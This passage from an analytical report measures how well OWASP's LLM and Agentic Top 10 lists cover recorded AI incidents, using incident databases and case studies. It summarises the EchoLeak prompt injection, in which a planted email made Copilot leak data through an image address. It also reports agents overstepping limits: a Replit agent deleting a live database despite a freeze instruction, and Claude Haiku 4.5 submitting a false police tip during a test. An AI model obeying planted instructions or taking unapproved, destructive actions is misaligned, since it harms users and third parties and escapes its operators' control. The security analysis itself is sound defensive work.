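The largest change over time is the growth of fraud and deepfakes. In the tracker's earlier version, malicious actors were behind 35% of all incidents but 57% of those reported in 2025. If the LLM Top 10 covers none of these incidents, it can cover at most 43% of the 2025 total. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. A security team tracking coverage from year to year could see it decline even if its applications and OWASP's list stayed the same.

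*RiskNet* (2026), another collection of news reports that uses the MIT taxonomy, has a different mix of incidents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 18% of its incidents, but only six of the AIID's 988 (0.6%) under the AIID's older set of labels. *RiskNet* also has 9% of its incidents under security vulnerabilities, 6% under privacy and 11% under false or misleading information. By the crosswalk above, these three categories would put its lower bound at at least 26%. Adding the 20% under lack of capability or robustness would raise the upper bound to at least 46%.

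Those figures aren't far from the AIID's 21% and 44%, despite the large difference in cyberattacks, because the crosswalk leaves out both cyberattacks and fraud. The range may therefore hold for other news-based collections, but it is too wide to show whether the LLM Top 10 covers one incident in five or nearly half.

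## Incidents that fit no entry, or several at once

The estimate for the AI Incident Database (AIID) ranges from 21% to 44%, partly because people can argue for or against a match in many incidents. A labeler who wants a match can nearly always find one, since words like "misinformation" and "poisoning" are much broader in everyday use than in OWASP's definitions. A few well-known cases show how far those definitions stretch.

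### Amazon's hiring tool had no language model

In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for scoring job applicants. Engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The closest entry is Data and Model Poisoning, but it doesn't fit. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, which also summarizes the other entries, describes poisoning as the manipulation of data to introduce "vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". Amazon's failure came from biased data, but nobody had manipulated it. The résumés accurately recorded who had applied, so checking them for tampering would not have revealed the problem.

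The tool also wasn't built on a large language model, which is why Lambros and Wilson treat biased hiring tools as out of scope. That reason is getting weaker. OWASP names bias from training data as one cause of Misinformation, so if a current chatbot favored men when ranking job applicants, the argument for a match would be better than it was for Amazon's tool. It would still be strained, because a ranking isn't true or false in the way a statement is. Misinformation would clearly apply if the chatbot invented a gap in somebody's employment to justify a low score. A news report about a hiring tool may not mention what kind of model it uses.

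Lambros and Wilson also list facial recognition that misidentifies people, recommendation engines that radicalize their users, and surveillance drones as themes among their out-of-scope records. They say an incident can fall outside the taxonomy because it involves AI other than a language model, or because it describes an effect on society instead of a technical weakness. All of their examples could be out of scope for the first reason alone, so a chatbot that radicalized somebody would be a better test of the second.

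### A deepfake that worked as intended

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

The Arup call does not fit OWASP's Misinformation entry, which covers a language model that produces false or misleading information in an application that relies on the model. The fraudsters' software produced the faces and voices they wanted, and Arup neither ran that software nor relied on it. The call does fit SC Media's broader summary of the entry, "the spread of credible-looking false information". Arup could have protected itself by calling the finance chief back on a known number, but companies need that rule against forged emails too.

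The company that made the video generator might reasonably file the fraud under Prompt Injection if the fraudsters had to trick its product into copying a real person's face, because that would mean a safeguard failed. Arup, and anyone labeling the incident from news reports, should still treat it as fitting no entry.

Other security researchers limit their scope in similar ways. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes and conventional classifiers that decide eligibility from their registry of agent failures. Bieringer and colleagues leave the offensive use of AI out of their taxonomy of AI security incidents.

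### A companion chatbot and a death by suicide

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of talking with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that the service had drawn him into a dependent and sexualized relationship and that one chatbot had presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist.

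This time the case centered on a language model. OWASP's Misinformation entry includes an example of a model that misrepresents its expertise, and it also discusses users who trust a model too much. If the allegation about the psychotherapist is right, that part of the case fits the entry quite well.

Most of the complaint would remain, though, if the chatbot had never told him anything false. A chatbot can keep a distressed child talking for hours, and fail to direct him to help, without making a factual error. OWASP's remedies for Misinformation, such as retrieving verified documents and checking answers against outside sources, wouldn't prevent this. Excessive Agency doesn't fit either, because it concerns what a model can do through its tools and permissions, while the complaint alleges that the conversation itself caused the harm.

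The companion chatbot case matches the list only in part, and a coverage figure can't show partial matches. An analyst who accepts any match would count the case as covered, yet a company could follow the list closely and still miss most of the danger. This gap is more serious than those in the hiring tool and Arup fraud cases, because a company that runs a companion chatbot is running an LLM application, and OWASP writes the list for such companies.

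### Reports that leave out the cause

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. Four days later, OpenAI explained that a bug in redis-py, an open-source library, had mixed up data between users and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

The first reports were enough to classify the incident correctly as Sensitive Information Disclosure, because that entry describes a result, and the result was visible from the start. That classification still held after OpenAI's explanation, which only added a possible second label, Supply Chain, if one reads that entry broadly enough to include accidental bugs in a library.

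Guessing works less well for entries that describe how something went wrong. An analyst might have put the 12-hour Copilot outage under Unbounded Consumption, but outages have many causes, and the news reports didn't establish the cause of this one. An analyst should label such records "unknown" rather than "out of scope" and report them separately.

Sources often leave out the information needed to label an incident. Kumar and colleagues found that for 390 of their 487 records (80%), the sources didn't establish whether any safeguard had worked.

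Some incidents would match no OWASP entry even with complete information. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) collects 150 failures of systems with several AI components, all with documented root causes, and sorts them into 23 types. The table lists four of those types, with counts calculated from the published percentages, and the OWASP entry with the closest definition to each.

| Type of failure | Incidents | LLM Top 10 entry |
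|---|---:|---|
| The model makes something up when its source material is cluttered | 12 | Misinformation |
| Users' questions no longer resemble the stored documents | 11 | None |
| One slow service makes others time out | 10 | None |
| The system retries a step forever | 9 | Unbounded Consumption, arguably |

Half of these 42 incidents fit no entry, although their causes are known. The two types without a match are reliability problems that can occur without an attacker. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses is about people exploiting the search of stored documents, so it doesn't cover incidents in which the search simply returned poor results.

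### One email and three entries

Several entries are a good fit for the incident in which an attacker's email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The email contained instructions, which Copilot read when it retrieved the message to answer a user's question. Copilot then put private data into the address of an image, and the software displaying the answer automatically fetched the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

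The planted instructions fall under Prompt Injection. The automatic fetch falls under Improper Output Handling, which explicitly includes this way of leaking data in the 2026 edition, according to Invicti. The leak falls under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

Recording all three labels is better than choosing one. An analyst who wants a single label could always use the one for the first step, since nothing else would have happened without it. That rule is consistent and fine for counting incidents, but it's a poor guide for the team fixing the product. The team can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, but it can stop the display from fetching images from unknown addresses.

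The choice doesn't change coverage, but it does change each entry's apparent share. When Kumar and colleagues labeled agent failures with OWASP's separate list for agents, they gave more than one entry to 350 of the 451 records within its scope. The entries' shares therefore add up to well over 100%.

### One video and three categories

An overlap affects coverage when one of the categories is outside the Top 10. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. It could go under Misinformation because the content is misleading, under Weaponized LLM Abuse because someone made it as a weapon, or under Cross-Modal Safety Bypass because it works through images and sound. The video would be uncovered only if it were classified as Weaponized LLM Abuse, since Misinformation is in the Top 10 and OWASP merged Cross-Modal Safety Bypass into the ten entries.

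If a labeler moved all 863 records under Weaponized LLM Abuse to Misinformation, coverage would rise by as much as

$$\frac{863}{6{,}639} \approx 13 \text{ percentage points}$$

with no change to the records or the list. The rise would be smaller if the 863 overlap with the out-of-scope records.

Lambros and Wilson regard the overlap as a real ambiguity in the categories. Their statistical model corrects for the classifier's mistakes but not for this ambiguity, because a label can be a mistake only if there is a right answer. They also found that the existing classifier filed too many records under Misinformation, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Cross-Modal Safety Bypass, and they put the precision of the last at 44%.

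The video's maker wanted something false and got it, so Misinformation fits no better than it did for the Arup fraud. Cross-Modal Safety Bypass requires that somebody got around a safeguard, and the video alone doesn't show that anybody did. Weaponized LLM Abuse doesn't require that, although its name is awkward if the video's generator wasn't a language model. On this reading of the definitions, the ten entries don't cover the video, and most records like it should count as uncovered.

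### Do invented court cases show a weakness?

Misinformation is harder to judge when the user wanted the truth. In the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing six court decisions that didn't exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and the reply was yes. In June 2023, the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

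There's a good argument that this was the lawyers' error and not a weakness in the application. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product that warns users that it can make mistakes. Anyone could have looked the cases up, and the output would have done no harm if somebody had. Kumar and colleagues similarly use a separate category in their registry, with 36 records, for events in which a person acted on a model's output, so that these don't count as actions by an agent.

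OWASP disagrees. It lists ChatGPT's invented legal cases as an example of Misinformation and treats users' excessive trust as a related problem that makes the damage worse. Several of the controls it recommends are also changes to the application. A legal research product could look up every citation in a database of court decisions and hide any it can't find. If a product can prevent an error at reasonable cost and doesn't, it makes sense to call that a weakness, even if a careful user would have caught the error.

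The argument about careless users is also weaker outside the law. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on AI hallucinations, cites an Air Canada passenger who asked the airline's own chatbot about its rules on discounts for bereaved travelers and was misled. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The paper also cites Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which made up content in transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor who reads such a transcript weeks later may have no recording to compare it with.

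Both explanations can be true. In the New York case, the application produced false citations and the lawyers failed to check them, and the harm required both. An analyst, unlike a court, doesn't have to decide who pays, only whether the failure belongs under an entry. By OWASP's definition it does. According to Invicti, the 2025 edition treated the problem mostly as users trusting fluent answers too much, while the 2026 edition puts more weight on wrong answers that trigger actions in other software. Then there may be no person to blame for failing to check.

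The answer greatly affects coverage of the AIID. In the batch of 148 incidents from May to July 2026, coverage would be 28% if all 41 incidents in the text-model themes fit an entry. It would fall to 15% if an analyst blamed the 19 of those incidents that involve legal and other formal records on the people who relied on the output.

For the database as a whole, 196 of the 308 incidents behind the 21% lower bound come from the misinformation domain. Rejecting all of them would leave

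$$\frac{308 - 196}{1{,}498} \approx 7.5\%$$

This is an extreme case, because few people would also excuse Air Canada. The same decision does not affect the sampled GitHub advisories, since none of them came under Misinformation. An analyst who reports coverage of news-based incidents should therefore give the figure with and without the Misinformation entry.

### Labels for known and suspected causes

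Better records of causes would settle some of these arguments. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a way to record causes even when public reports leave them out. Its Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy has separate labels for a system's intended purpose, the technology it used and the technical problems that made it fail. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", link it to the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning.

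AIID incident 72 illustrates how annotators infer the likely causes of a failure. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The reports make it obvious that the system's goal was translation, but they contain much less about how the software worked. The annotators therefore look up earlier incidents that involved translation and ask experts which technologies such systems tend to use. Once they have identified a likely technology, they repeat the search to find likely causes of the failure.

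Pittaras and McGregor had labeled 41 incidents this way, about 12% of the database at the time. The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, or 7.41 labels in total. Across all three types, 49% of the labels were known and 51% were potential.

Those averages make causes look better documented than they are, because the goal is nearly always known. If every goal label was known, the known share of the remaining labels was

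$$\frac{0.4868 \times 7.41 - 1.20}{2.43 + 3.78} \approx 39\%$$

About three in five of the technology and cause labels combined were informed guesses. Pittaras and McGregor used annotators with PhD-level expertise but report no test of whether two annotators would make the same guesses.

The distinction between known and potential would also be useful for OWASP labels. An analyst could calculate coverage with only the known labels, then with both kinds, to show readers how much of the result depends on guesswork.

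A GMF label can still be too general to identify an OWASP entry. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, for which the recorded cause was "distributional bias". This suggests a problem with the chatbot's training data, but it doesn't show whether someone corrupted the data on purpose. The incident belongs under Data and Model Poisoning if someone did, and under no entry otherwise.

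Pittaras and McGregor wrote in 2022 that they were ready to apply GMF to the whole AIID, which has since grown about fivefold. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that none of the several taxonomies the AIID hosts, including GMF, covers every incident.

Sidhu and colleagues also point out that a taxonomy based on technology becomes outdated. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. GMF avoids this because annotators can add labels as technology changes, but someone then has to relabel the older records, or comparisons over time become unreliable.

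### A reporting form for security incidents

Bieringer and colleagues prefer to get the cause of an AI security incident from the people who know it, so their taxonomy is a form that organizations fill in afterward. It keeps vulnerabilities and incidents in separate, linked records because one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.

The vulnerability record covers the model and its version, the system prompt, the sources of the data, weights and code, and the method of attack. The incident record covers who had access to what, which safeguards were in place, whether the attacker got around them and what harm followed. A labeler who had this information would rarely have to guess which OWASP entry applied.

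The team began in mid-2024 by asking twelve specialists what they would want in such a form. Two authors tried a draft on 16 incidents and revised it, and then three authors independently tagged five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people share by the number that either used. Agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71. That's good for open-ended tags, but five incidents is a small sample, and people who helped write a form should understand it better than strangers do. The coders disagreed most about the type of harm, and also about whether the same thing could happen to other systems. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55.

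Some early reviewers found the form bureaucratic and said it asked for information that the person reporting might not know or that a company wouldn't want to share. No redesign can fully overcome companies' reluctance, because the details most useful to a labeler are often the most embarrassing to the company.

The form also wouldn't settle the arguments about Misinformation. Most cases would fall outside it, although OWASP puts them on a security list. Bieringer and colleagues ask about the attacker's intent to confirm that an event is a security incident, and they consider unethical uses of AI fundamentally different because there is no attacker. But they define an AI security incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Integrity includes accuracy, and their guidance for this field mentions wrong results and bias, so the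 invented court cases and even Amazon's hiring tool might seem to qualify.

### What has followed

In late 2025, ETSI, a European standards organization, chose the taxonomy as the basis for a standard on exchanging information about AI security incidents. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out a decentralized system for organizations to find each other's incident records. *Part 2* (2026) defines a common format for those records that follows the OECD's reporting framework. ETSI also plans a Part 3 for security incidents, where most of the fields from Bieringer and colleagues' form would seem to belong.

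While preparing Part 1, ETSI found that people working on AI safety needed different information from people working on AI security. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, also separates accidents from deliberate attacks, and warns that the OECD's framework has too little security information for security teams to adopt it widely. The LLM Top 10 covers both kinds of incident in one list, so an analyst measuring its coverage will need records of both.

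Bieringer and colleagues are now extending their form to AI agents, with feedback from another 20 experts.

Legal duties may do more than voluntary forms to reveal the causes of incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, these reports should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. But the reports go to the authorities, so they will improve public incident records only if the authorities publish them.

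## Incidents involving AI agents and the separate OWASP list for agents

OWASP has a separate list for AI agents, the Agentic Top 10, so an agent's failure can fall under that list, the LLM Top 10, or both. The most detailed labels for agent incidents come from the Agent Incident Registry, which uses the Agentic Top 10. Almost all of the registry's incidents fit a category on that list, but much of this coverage results from how the registry's makers chose and labeled the records.

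### Components and actors

Cyber Security News reports that the 2026 LLM Top 10 distinguishes an "LLM as a component" from an "LLM as an actor". A component produces text, and the application around it determines how that text is used. An actor has tools, lasting memory and permission to act, so it can take several steps before a person sees any result. OWASP tells teams that run actors to use both the LLM list and the separate list for agents.

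The Agentic Top 10 came out on 9 December 2025, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. The LLM Top 10 already had an entry for Excessive Agency, but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project wanted to cover agent security in more depth.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example of a problem that one entry can't describe well. A coding assistant accidentally passes a powerful GitHub access token to a second agent that should have fewer permissions. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private code repository public, which the token allows it to do.

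The table summarizes Sotiropoulos's definitions and the rules that Kumar and colleagues use to classify each entry in their registry. The right-hand column gives the closest match in the LLM Top 10, based on the definitions.

| Agentic Top 10 entry | What goes wrong | Nearest LLM Top 10 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent tries to do | Prompt Injection |
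| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Excessive Agency |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Credentials or permissions reach further than the task requires | Excessive Agency |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a hostile or altered tool, model or add-on | Supply Chain |
| Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that it should not have been able to run | Improper Output Handling |
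| Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored material distorts later decisions | Prompt Injection, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents or workflows | None |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts misleading output and approves a harmful action | Misinformation |
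| Rogue Agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its function or authority | Excessive Agency, in part |

The two entries without a match mostly concern systems in which several agents work together. Sotiropoulos describes a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents that trust its alert and shut down the network. The LLM Top 10 might cover the first agent's mistake, but it has no entry for how the mistake spreads.

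The agentic list also has gaps. For example, none of its entries is mainly about the cost of computation, so a team that used only that list could overlook Unbounded Consumption.

### How the registry chose its records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

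The team included a record only if it had a web page they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that established the event or the flaw. Another 52 leads had no such page, so the team left them out of the statistics. Kumar and colleagues point out that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim, not that every detail is right.

They also sorted the records by how each event became public:

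| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Well over half of the records are disclosures and demonstrations, and almost none of those involved actual harm. The registry is therefore more like a list of vulnerabilities than the AI Incident Database is.

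Kumar and colleagues then compared each record with the Agentic Top 10. They marked 36 as out of scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems without generative AI, and assigned at least one entry to each of the other 451. Record coverage is therefore 451 out of 487, or 93%, and 100% when counting only in-scope records.

### Why full coverage is weak evidence

The registry excludes much of what the Agentic Top 10 doesn't cover. Besides the deepfakes and eligibility classifiers mentioned earlier, Kumar and colleagues excluded audits of biased output and disputes over training data. They also excluded most text-only jailbreaks, in which a user writes prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, unless a concrete security or safety control failed. Five of the ten consecutive AI Incident Database incidents discussed earlier involved people using AI-generated images or voices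 against others. Kumar and colleagues would have excluded all five before looking for a matching OWASP entry.

Each record also had to involve a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use, retrieval or delegated authority. The entries in the OWASP list for agents describe failures of these mechanisms, so an admitted record was already likely to match an entry.

Two of the labeling rules together cover nearly any harmful action by an agent. Tool Misuse and Exploitation applies if an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges. Rogue Agents applies if an agent behaves harmfully outside its intended function or authorized scope.

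The records have 964 labels, an average of 2.14 per in-scope record. The average may be high because agent failures involve several problems in sequence, or because the entries are so broad that most incidents meet the rules for several, but the totals don't show which.

Software rules supplied all the labels for 175 of the 451 in-scope records. The other 276 have an explicit override or at least one label that a curator assigned earlier. Counting only those 276 would reduce coverage to 57% of the registry. That figure is probably too low, because Kumar and colleagues don't say that the curator looked for an entry in the other 175 cases and found none.

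Kumar and colleagues also didn't measure whether two people would choose the same labels. One curator made or settled the original decisions. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the paper rightly doesn't report an agreement score. A useful test would give a sample of the records to two new labelers, who could choose "an agent failure that fits no entry" as well as "out of scope".

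Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 come from one independent research site, embracethered.com. Security researchers usually look for types of attack they already know, and OWASP's contributors know the same types. A registry with more reports from ordinary users might contain more failures that don't fit OWASP's categories.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which creates a conflict of interest in collecting and labeling the records. But they present the crosswalk as an index for finding similar cases, not as proof that OWASP's list is complete, and they warn against using its counts to estimate how common each risk is.

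The registry has no labels from the LLM Top 10, so its 93% can't be compared directly with the estimate of 21% to 44% for the AI Incident Database.

### Accidents on a security list

Of the 92 failures without an attacker, 87 had realized harm, which is 47% of the 184 such records. A security list that covered only attacks would miss these failures, which include destructive commands and material that an agent published without being told to.

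The published counts imply that 44 of the 92 accidents involved physical machines controlled by AI other than LLMs, so an LLM might have been at fault in at most 48.

Even if all 36 out-of-scope records were accidents, at least 56 of the 92 accidents received an agentic entry. That count depends partly on how Kumar and colleagues worded their rules. Sotiropoulos's short definition of Human-Agent Trust Exploitation begins with attackers who exploit a user's trust, while the registry's rule requires only that a person relies too heavily on incorrect output and acts on it. Sotiropoulos's slides label the definitions a release candidate, so OWASP's final wording may be closer to the registry's.

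OWASP intends to cover some accidents. Excessive Agency can occur without an attacker, since a model can misuse an unnecessary permission by mistake. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Steve Wilson advises teams to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to control what it can access and do. A limit on deleting files works whether an attacker or the model's own error caused the command.

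Other precautions work only against attacks. A filter for malicious instructions won't stop an agent that misunderstands an ordinary request. Tests can have the same limitation. InjecAgent tests agents on 1,054 cases that combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. Every case contains an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong database during a routine cleanup.

Neither list covers every accident. *Compound AI System Reliability* describes slow services and outdated document searches, which can make an agent useless even if it has no excessive permissions. A slow service might fall under Cascading Failures, though, if the delay spread to other agents.

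### Three incidents under both lists

The labels below follow the two lists' definitions. For each of the first two incidents, the first agentic label matches the one Sotiropoulos and colleagues use.

| Incident | Attacker? | LLM Top 10 | Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database deletion, July 2025 | No | Excessive Agency | Rogue Agents; Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Researchers demonstrated the attack | Prompt Injection; Improper Output Handling; Sensitive Information Disclosure | Agent Goal Hijack; arguably Identity and Privilege Abuse |
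| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | No | Excessive Agency; Misinformation is doubtful | Tool Misuse and Exploitation; arguably Rogue Agents |

Replit's coding agent was able to delete a live database, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to do so. According to the registry, the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. This is a clear case of Excessive Agency because the agent had a dangerous permission and no person had to confirm its use.

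Which agentic label fits depends on what "authorized" means. If it means what the agent's credentials allowed, Tool Misuse and Exploitation fits, because the agent stayed within its privileges. Rogue Agents fits if authorization also depends on the user's instruction to freeze all changes, which the agent violated. Both readings are reasonable, but Excessive Agency is the most useful of the three labels for preventing a repeat because it identifies the permission that should be removed. A team that thinks of the agent as "rogue" may work on the model's behavior and leave that permission in place.

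EchoLeak is a flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Fidelis Security gives its identifier as CVE-2025-32711, so the same flaw can appear in both the CVE register and an incident database.

Agent Goal Hijack describes the planted instructions. Identity and Privilege Abuse arguably applies too because, as Sotiropoulos notes, Copilot leaked the data using the victim's permissions. No entry in the agentic list fits the automatic loading of an image from the attacker's address. Unexpected Code Execution comes closest, but loading an image doesn't run code. The LLM Top 10 covers the image loading under Improper Output Handling, so a team that used only the agentic list could miss one of the easier fixes.

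The line between component and actor is also blurry in EchoLeak. The registry puts Copilot at the lowest of its four levels of autonomy because the user had started the interaction and Copilot had no continuing task. The registry still counts the incident as an action by an agent, since no person chose to send the request that leaked the data. Sotiropoulos describes a variant in which the hidden text instructs Copilot to email the conversation and earlier attachments to an outsider. Excessive Agency would also apply to that variant if Copilot could send the email without approval.

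On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message Claude submitted, which claimed that the writer had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. The website gave no description of a perpetrator.

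Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and went no further, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

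Excessive Agency fits because the model could send messages to real organizations without anyone approving them. Misinformation is a less certain fit because, although the tip was false and might have seemed credible, the police weren't using an LLM application and nobody acted on the tip. The department couldn't have prevented the incident by working through either checklist, but Anthropic could have blocked form submissions or run the test on copies of the pages.

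Of the agentic labels, Tool Misuse and Exploitation fits the false homicide tip better than Rogue Agents, because the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping before submission. If its instructions told it to stop at that point, Rogue Agents fits that incident better.

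### What 26% agreement means

Lambros and Wilson tried their labeling method on a separate set of 46 agent incidents. When they classified these against the 20 candidates for the LLM Top 10, they reproduced 26% of the label assignments. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the Agentic Top 10, had selected the incidents independently and supplied them.

If each incident had one label, about 12 of the 46 matched. With so few incidents, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 16% to 40%. That interval also assumes the 46 were a random sample, which they probably weren't.

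The 26% is the rate at which the classifier and the Initiative agree on a label, not the share of agent incidents that the LLM Top 10 covers. As in the main corpus, they can choose different labels that are both on the list, so all 46 incidents could be covered despite the low agreement. They could also agree on one of the six candidates that OWASP left off the list, and that incident would be uncovered.

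The result casts doubt on how many agent incidents belong under each entry. Some disagreement is unavoidable when several entries fit an incident and a classifier has to choose one. If every incident fit three entries equally well, as EchoLeak does, two labelers who each picked one of the three at random would agree only a third of the time. The 26% could therefore reflect overlapping entries as much as mistakes. It could also reflect differences between the two groups' labeling rules, which Lambros and Wilson don't compare.

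Lambros and Wilson call the check "corroboration, not proof". Even "corroboration" seems generous, since about three-quarters of the assignments didn't match. Publishing both labels for each of the 46 incidents would show how many disagreements were between two entries on the list and how many would change coverage.

OWASP's roundup of exploits from July to September 2026 matches each selected incident to both the LLM Top 10 and the Agentic Top 10, so an analyst could use it to see which entries tend to occur together. The analyst couldn't use it to measure coverage, because OWASP selected the incidents and gave every one a match. To measure coverage, someone would have to label the registry's 487 records with entries from the LLM Top 10 and allow "none" as an answer.

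## What incident coverage says about the worth of a checklist

A checklist should stop people from overlooking things, so one way to judge it is by the share of recorded failures it covers. By that standard, the LLM Top 10 does badly on the AI Incident Database (AIID), where it covers an estimated 21% to 44% of incidents, and fairly well on GitHub's advisories for LLM software, where it covers more than 80%.

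This argument depends on three premises that are each only partly true: that the list is meant to cover the recorded failures, that the record reflects the real risk, and that matching an incident to a list entry leads to a useful control.

### What the list is for

OWASP describes the 2026 edition as a guide to the "most critical security risks" facing applications built on LLMs. It doesn't promise to cover every failure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the list is meant to help developers, data scientists and security professionals set priorities. On that view, most of the AIID incidents it leaves out don't count against it. For example, the builder of an LLM application can't stop a stranger from cloning a voice with somebody else's software.

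People who use the list may expect more from it than OWASP intends. Real Python says security teams use it as a "coverage checklist" when they model threats and test their own systems by attacking them. If a team skips a risk because the list omits it, the team is still exposed to that risk, even though OWASP's aim was more modest.

A fairer test would count a miss only if the failure occurred in an LLM application and no other list the team uses covers it. This would exclude cross-site scripting in a chat page, which the Web Top 10 covers, but still count the companion chatbot that allegedly drew a boy into a dependent relationship. OWASP could call the chatbot case a safety problem rather than a security problem, but it doesn't apply that distinction strictly, since its list includes Misinformation, which needs no attacker.

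Priorities also depend on how much damage a failure does, which a coverage figure doesn't measure. Suppose 90 incidents cost $1,000 each and ten cost $1 million each. A list that covers only the ten expensive incidents covers 10% of the record but 99% of the losses.

### A list can have good coverage and a bad order

Coverage depends on which entries are on the list, not on their order. If 60 of 100 incidents are type A, 30 are type B and ten are type C, a list that ranks the types C, B, A covers every incident, even though it reverses their order by frequency. If there were also 900 incidents of other types, a list that ranked the three types A, B, C would have them in the right order but cover only 10% of the 1,000 incidents.

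The order of the entries matters to a team that can't work through all ten. The first three in the 2026 edition are Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency. Those three cover between 20 and 48 of the 100 advisories in Shifat and colleagues' sample, depending on how much they overlap. The misinformation domain accounts for 13% of the AIID's incidents, but Misinformation is seventh on the list, so a team that stopped after three entries wouldn't reach it.

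### How the vote and the incident record compare

Lambros and Wilson asked whether the risks that practitioners consider most important also have the most recorded incidents. About 29 respondents scored each of the 20 candidate risks for importance, and the median score determined each one's rank in the vote. Lambros and Wilson compared this ranking with the incident ranking from OWASP's corpus, after correcting for classifier errors.

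They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes a near miss less than a wide one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The result was 0.20, meaning the rankings disagreed about a fifth less than chance would predict. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be slightly worse than chance or fairly good. The comparison includes only 17 candidates because Lambros and Wilson couldn't cross-check the incident rates of the other three.

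Five candidates had the largest mismatches. The ranges in parentheses are the intervals that Lambros and Wilson report.

| Candidate | Rank in the vote | Rank in the incident record | On the 2026 list? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | Yes |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | Yes |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | No |
| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | No |
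| Weaponized LLM Abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | No |

The two ranges overlap for every candidate except Prompt Injection and Misinformation, so those are the clearest mismatches.

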